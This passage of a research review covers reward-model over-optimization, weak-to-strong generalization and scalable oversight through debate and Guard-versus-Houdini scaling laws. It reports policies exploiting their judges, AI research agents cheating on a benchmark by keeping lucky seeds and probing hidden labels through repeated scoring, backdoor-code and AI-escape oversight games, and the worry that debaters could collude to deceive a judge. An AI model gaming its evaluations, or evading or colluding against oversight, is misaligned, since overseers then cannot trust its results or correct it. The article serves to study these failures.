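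The gold judge had 15 times as many parameters as the Llama policy, though it uses only part of them for each word it writes. It was also much more capable. The strategy also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts. That placed an 8B model above Gemini 2.5. The policies built on the other two models didn't do as well on this benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

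The policy trained against a 4B judge that had been trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b, not against gpt-oss-120b itself. One plausible explanation is that distillation passed on the larger model's weaknesses along with its standards. That would explain why distillation mattered, since a strategy that exploited the small judge's weaknesses would also tend to work on the large one.

These results undermine the idea that a labeler is safe if it is sufficiently larger than the policy. They are also a problem for the experiments, because a gold judge can't reveal over-optimization that deceives it.

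### Does reasoning make a judge harder to exploit?

Raychev and colleagues found nearly the opposite about reasoning. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The researchers rated policies on the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The average policy lost 130 points between its peak and the end of training with a reasoning judge, and 60 with a judge that answered immediately.

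More training could make a reasoning judge less useful. An earlier checkpoint of a 4B judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a stronger policy than a later one with 82.3%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, an approach that also failed for Liu, Yu and colleagues. One study's gold judge reasoned before scoring, while the other's answered immediately. In each study, the better results came from judges that worked the same way as the gold judge, possibly because they shared its preferences, including its mistaken ones.

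Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. When they asked a different judge, a 235B model, to compare policies from the two kinds of training, it preferred the immediate judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. A policy could also earn high gold ratings despite an obvious defect. One policy trained by an immediate judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line at its highest-rated point. Neither study used human ratings, so it remains open whether reasoning makes a labeler more robust.

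### Knowing when to stop

If quality rises before it falls, a developer can try to stop at the peak. The usual KL penalty is a crude way to do this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty just made the policy stop sooner along the same curve. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with the 14B judge, and the policy over-optimized with all of them. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the weakest penalty gave the best result, so a strong penalty can also end useful training too early.

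The labeler's own scores can't show where the peak is. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run by Raychev and colleagues, a 4B policy's rating from its own 4B judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how probable the same policy found those responses without the rubric. The average difference per token is

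$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the mean log-probability of a response's tokens. If it is $-0.9$ with the rubric and $-1.2$ without it, $\Delta$ is $-0.3$. As the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it, $\Delta$ moves toward zero.

In all four of their main runs, $\Delta$ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, but the training judge's score was still at or near its maximum at the end. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, stopping early would have helped considerably. The medical policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

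This signal could be useful when no available judge is more capable than the policy. But it only shows whether the policy has learned the rubric, not whether the rubric is complete. The four runs also used a single 7B model as the policy.

### Fresh labels

Another remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses and train a new reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same. Each round adds $\frac{d}{k}\big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, so the total is

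$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The gain over a single round is $b\,d\log k$. With $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.2$ and $d = 7.39$, one round gives a gold score of about 1.5 and four rounds give about 3.5. The four-round figure is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as useful as the first and that distances add up. Fresh labels also don't reduce the errors captured by $a$.

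Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF over four rounds. The reward models had 70M and 160M parameters and the policy had 410M, so the policy was always larger. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, and training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest labels. With most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

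A reward model smaller than the policy can therefore remain useful if it is updated with labels from a source that can still judge the new responses. In this experiment, that source was a 7B gold judge, about 17 times the policy's size. Adding more labels improves quality slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the achievable quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would add only about 22%.

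*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a policy without a separate labeler. Its judge learns to tell the policy's answers from good reference answers and keeps training as the policy improves. As in delta learning, the source of each answer supplies the label. The method matched or beat training with exact checks on arithmetic, code and chemistry, and both the judge's capacity and its continued training were important. If the policy is more capable than its labeler, someone would still have to supply reference answers better than the policy's own.

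### Stronger judges and outside checks

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% of both. The table shows the share of each judge's new credit during training that the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
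|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but of the same kinds, such as giving full credit when a response met only half of a criterion. Parameter count again predicted quality poorly. The 20B gpt-oss model agreed with the panel on more than 90% of criteria, while a 30B Qwen3 model agreed on 61.9% in medicine and 67.5% in science.

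A stronger judge also couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the policy was trained with the stronger judge, models judging with the rubric preferred it to the original, but models judging without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

An exact check avoids most of these problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, and that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they are costly and the policy might exploit them.

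Exact checks can also show which imperfect judges are safe to use. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built an exact checker from rules written as code and degraded it in seven ways, including handing the decision to a language model. It then trained a 4B policy against each degraded version while the exact checker scored every response. Errors that left the ranking of responses intact did no harm, and the language model's errors were of this kind. So a judge's mistakes are not always exploitable, and a developer can look for the exploitable ones on tasks with known answers before relying on the judge elsewhere. It is much less certain how well such a test carries over to tasks that no program can check.

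## Supervising a model that is more capable than its labeler

Over-optimization limits how long a developer can train a policy against a labeler, but the policy might still become better than its labeler before reaching that limit. OPT-125M, for example, improved policies a hundred times its size by labeling fixed pairs of chat replies, but those replies were easy to read. Supervision is harder when the labeler can't follow the policy's work, such as a proof too advanced for it. Researchers can't yet test this with people supervising a superhuman model, so they have a weak model supervise a stronger one on tasks with known answers.

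### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up the standard version of this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see what it can do with perfect labels.

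Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR). If $W$ is the weak supervisor's accuracy, $S$ the student's and $C$ the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers (the ceiling), then

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied every label, including the wrong ones, would have a PGR of zero. Any positive PGR means the student outperforms its supervisor.

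PGR was positive in almost every setting. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | falls |
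| Predicting human raters' preferences (ChatGPT's reward-model data) | about 10%, almost never above 20% | little change |

The last row is the closest to preference labeling, because the supervisor labels which of two responses is better and the student becomes a reward model. It is also the weakest result. If the supervisor were right on 60% of pairs and the ceiling were 75%, a student with a PGR of 10% would be right on 61.5%.

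Burns and colleagues do not explain the difference between tasks. One possibility is that a model learns during pretraining to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, but has to learn from the labels what ChatGPT's raters liked. In an experiment consistent with this explanation, they first trained the student to predict the text of all the responses, good and bad, with no indication of which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, presumably because it made the student more familiar with the material. When they also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

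### When a student corrects errors and when it copies them

The student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, so it is surprising that it doesn't reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes. Given unlimited data and enough training, it should reproduce them all. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the capability gap was large. The student's accuracy rose at first and then fell, often before the student had seen all the data once. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to memorize them.

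A student corrects errors most easily when they don't fit any pattern it can readily learn. There is a geometric version of this idea. Suppose the functions a student can learn form a convex set that contains the truth $f^*$, and training picks the function $f_s$ in that set closest to the supervisor's labels $f_w$. Then

$$\|f_s - f^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|f_w - f^*\|^2 - \|f_s - f_w\|^2,$$

where each term is a mean squared difference. The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the student ends up 0.09 away from the labels, the student's error is at most 0.16. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to losses that compare probability distributions. For classification, it finds that a poor or badly calibrated supervisor still limits the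 student, and that training for too long makes the student overfit the weak labels.

In this picture, the student drops the part of the error that it can't represent and keeps the rest. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.25, of which the student drops 0.20, and another has an error of 0.16, of which it drops 0.02. The student ends up with an error of 0.05 from the less accurate supervisor and 0.14 from the more accurate one. A different student might drop different errors, so which supervisor is better can depend on the student.

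Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's advantage can come from better regularization (limits on how closely a model fits its data) or from pretraining, when the student learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and already has the hard ones. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) adds greater capacity and early stopping to the usual explanations, then studies a case with none of these advantages, varying the number of labeled examples. These proofs concern models much simpler than language models, so they don't establish what happened in the OpenAI experiments.

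The more practical approach, used by Burns and colleagues, is to add a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less when the two models were close in capability, and sometimes reduced performance.

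The student's confidence is less useful when the student shares the supervisor's bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where both the supervisor and the data contain a misleading pattern, such as one tied to a demographic group. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about, which can only work if the bias affects those examples less than the others.

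### Handing the problem to automated researchers

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to AI agents at Anthropic. A 0.5B Qwen model supervised a 4B one, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. The agents' best method reached 0.97.

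One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how a student can use a label without simply believing it. Suppose the student initially gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B and is right on 60% of such pairs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is now

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73.$$

The student trains on this probability instead of the label B. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the same calculation would give A only a 31% chance of being correct, so B would be the more likely answer. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability for different kinds of pairs without access to the correct answers, and repeats the process as the student improves.

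A PGR of 0.97 on preference data is a large improvement on the 0.1 achieved in 2023, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could use test scores to guide their search. They also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't expected. They tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and worked out some hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The human researchers spent far fewer hours, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of cheap, persistent search than for either side having better ideas.

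Tests on new data are more informative. The best method also worked on math and coding after some retuning. Another worked on math but failed on coding because it depended on the student's first guesses, which were poor there. The researchers also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data and training system. Accuracy improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They think the starting model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped.

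Across these results, the student recovers most of the gap when it can already largely work out the answer. In that case, the labeler mainly has to show which question to answer, and a small labeler can do that. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines what happens to reward models trained this way when the preferences differ from those in the training data.

### Errors that models share

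If a student is to correct its supervisor, the two have to make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a useful measure has to subtract that. The version they started from is

$$k = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}},$$

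where $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models with 80% accuracy would match on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions by chance. If they actually match on 84%, $k$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

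They trained students of 7B to 9B parameters on labels from supervisors of 1B to 3B, on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Combined knowledge of supervisor and correctly trained student | 89.2% |

The supervisor was much smaller than the student and weaker in general capability, but Goel and colleagues had fine-tuned it on correct answers, so it was more accurate at the task than the student was before the student's training began. The experiment therefore poorly represents a labeler that understands the task less well than the policy does.

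Students gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, so differing errors explain only part of the pattern. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. That student was also right on 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor had answered correctly. Students therefore learned some new things from their supervisors and also made better use of what they already knew.

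In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A 72B Qwen model marked 71% of a 7B Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate 70B Llama model's answers. A larger labeler from the policy's own family may therefore miss errors that a smaller labeler from another family would catch. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions and models available in early 2025.

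### Better writers make less visible errors

A labeler's accuracy also depends on which model's work it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to write answers and to judge them, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges wrote out their reasoning, then accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one.

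When judging answers to math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, even though it has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. Wrong answers from weaker models often contained contradictions or careless mistakes. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason correctly from it, so their answers looked sound.

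Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers. If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 92% of the accepted answers are right. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right, barely more than the 80% without selection. Training could still help, because the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. But the signal is so weak that a small bias toward convincing errors could reverse it.

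A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard math problems, judges' accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, leveled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B helped about equally little in selecting among a strong writer's answers, raising the accuracy of the accepted answers by at most about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a bigger judge alone can't solve the problem. They didn't train any policies on these verdicts, and later judges may do better, but the result weakens the case for keeping a labeler slightly ahead of the policy.

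### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

One way to help a weak judge is to have capable models explain the problem to it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Debate rests on the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge who couldn't find the flaw can still recognize it once the other model points it out.

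Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this at Google DeepMind on nine sets of two-choice questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. For some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. For the others, the judge and debaters had the same information and could differ only in ability.

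Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task. However, consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in earlier consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

A judge that answers the question alone is a more demanding baseline for debate. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but showing the judge the article worked better. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B worse. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse when that model was judging its own copies. Debate therefore helped least when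 the gap between debaters and judge was in ability, which is the gap that matters for supervising a superhuman policy.

The most encouraging result came when the model could choose which answer to defend, as a policy in training would. In consultancy, the judge believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on those verdicts could reinforce the consultant's errors. In debate, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices, though it also rejected more of the right ones. Stronger debaters made verdicts slightly more accurate overall.

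Kenton and colleagues only prompted their models to debate and never trained them to win. Such training might make a model more honest or just more persuasive. The study also used no human judges, and the debaters had already been trained to be honest, which may have made it harder for them to defend false answers.

### How large a gap can oversight cross?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch the other model, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model has one Elo rating as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as a Houdini, $E_H$, and the Guard wins with probability

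$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, which is calculated from people's votes. A model's skill at a game can stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once play is nearly perfect.

The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's. With that lead, the overseen model would win about 91% of ordinary comparisons between the two.

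| Game | Guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In backdoor code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the Guard, mainly because more of its backdoors worked rather than because they were better hidden. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, though, because guessing would succeed about half the time if the judge chooses between two answers, as in Kenton and colleagues' design.

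The estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the Houdini leads the Guard by 500 points in general rating and 300 points at the game, and each point of general rating adds one point of skill in either role. In a single game, the Guard wins 15% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them splits the oversight into two games, and the overseen model leads by only 50 points in each. The Guard's side has a 43% chance of winning each game and an 18% chance of winning both. Three steps narrow the gaps further and raise the chance per game to 55%, but the Guard's side must win all three games, and its chance of doing so is only 16%.

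This calculation assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its Guard has beaten it, which is a lot to infer from a game. Models in the wargame played roles in a story, and the backdoors only had to get past automated tests, so they were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues also note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the calculation does show that several levels of oversight aren't automatically safer than one.

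### What the experimenters knew

The right answers were known in all of these experiments. Burns and colleagues used them to train the supervisors and to check the students many times while developing their methods, and Anthropic's agents used them to improve their score. Nobody could calculate PGR for a policy beyond human ability on tasks that people can't check, so those relying on a method might not be able to tell whether it had recovered 90% of the gap or 10%.

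The tasks were also ones that people can do or check, at least with the right expertise. The strong models had therefore read human discussions of similar questions during pretraining, and the weak labels may only have had to bring out that knowledge. Pretraining data would contain no such examples of a superhuman skill. Burns and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that weak supervision can still work without such examples. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a vision model that had learned from images without labels, and that model still became much more accurate than AlexNet.

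Another difference is that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. The large students in the 2023 experiments were surprisingly bad at imitating small models' mistakes, which helped them. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it is probably very good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. A student supervised by people could learn to give the answer they would approve of, even when it knows a better one. In that case, the 2023 experiments would be too optimistic about human supervision.

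### Optimists and skeptics

The main argument for optimism comes from Burns and colleagues, who say that a weak supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows" rather than teach it anything new. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user wanted. On this view, the labeler's size matters little as long as its labels identify the right question. Wen and colleagues' results on small models support this argument. Kenton and colleagues remain hopeful about debate because neither their judges nor their debaters had been trained for it.

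Some of the same researchers also give reasons for skepticism. Burns and colleagues expect ordinary training on human feedback to scale poorly to superhuman models without new methods. Goel and colleagues worry that more capable models share more blind spots, and Zhou and colleagues found that stronger writers' mistakes were harder to catch. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, argues that as feedback relies less on independent evidence, it becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and to policies that exploit them.

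Much of the disagreement is about whether a strong model already represents what its developers want, and whether weak labels are enough to distinguish that from what merely pleases the labeler. The optimists have good evidence for language tasks with definite answers. Their evidence for preferences is one very high score on a 4B model, and an attempt to apply a related method to a production model failed.

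This work also lacks the experiment most directly relevant to policies, which is training one with a student as the reward model. Burns and colleagues measured how well their students predicted preferences, and Wen and colleagues also stopped at prediction. Neither study therefore shows whether such a reward model would withstand over-optimization.
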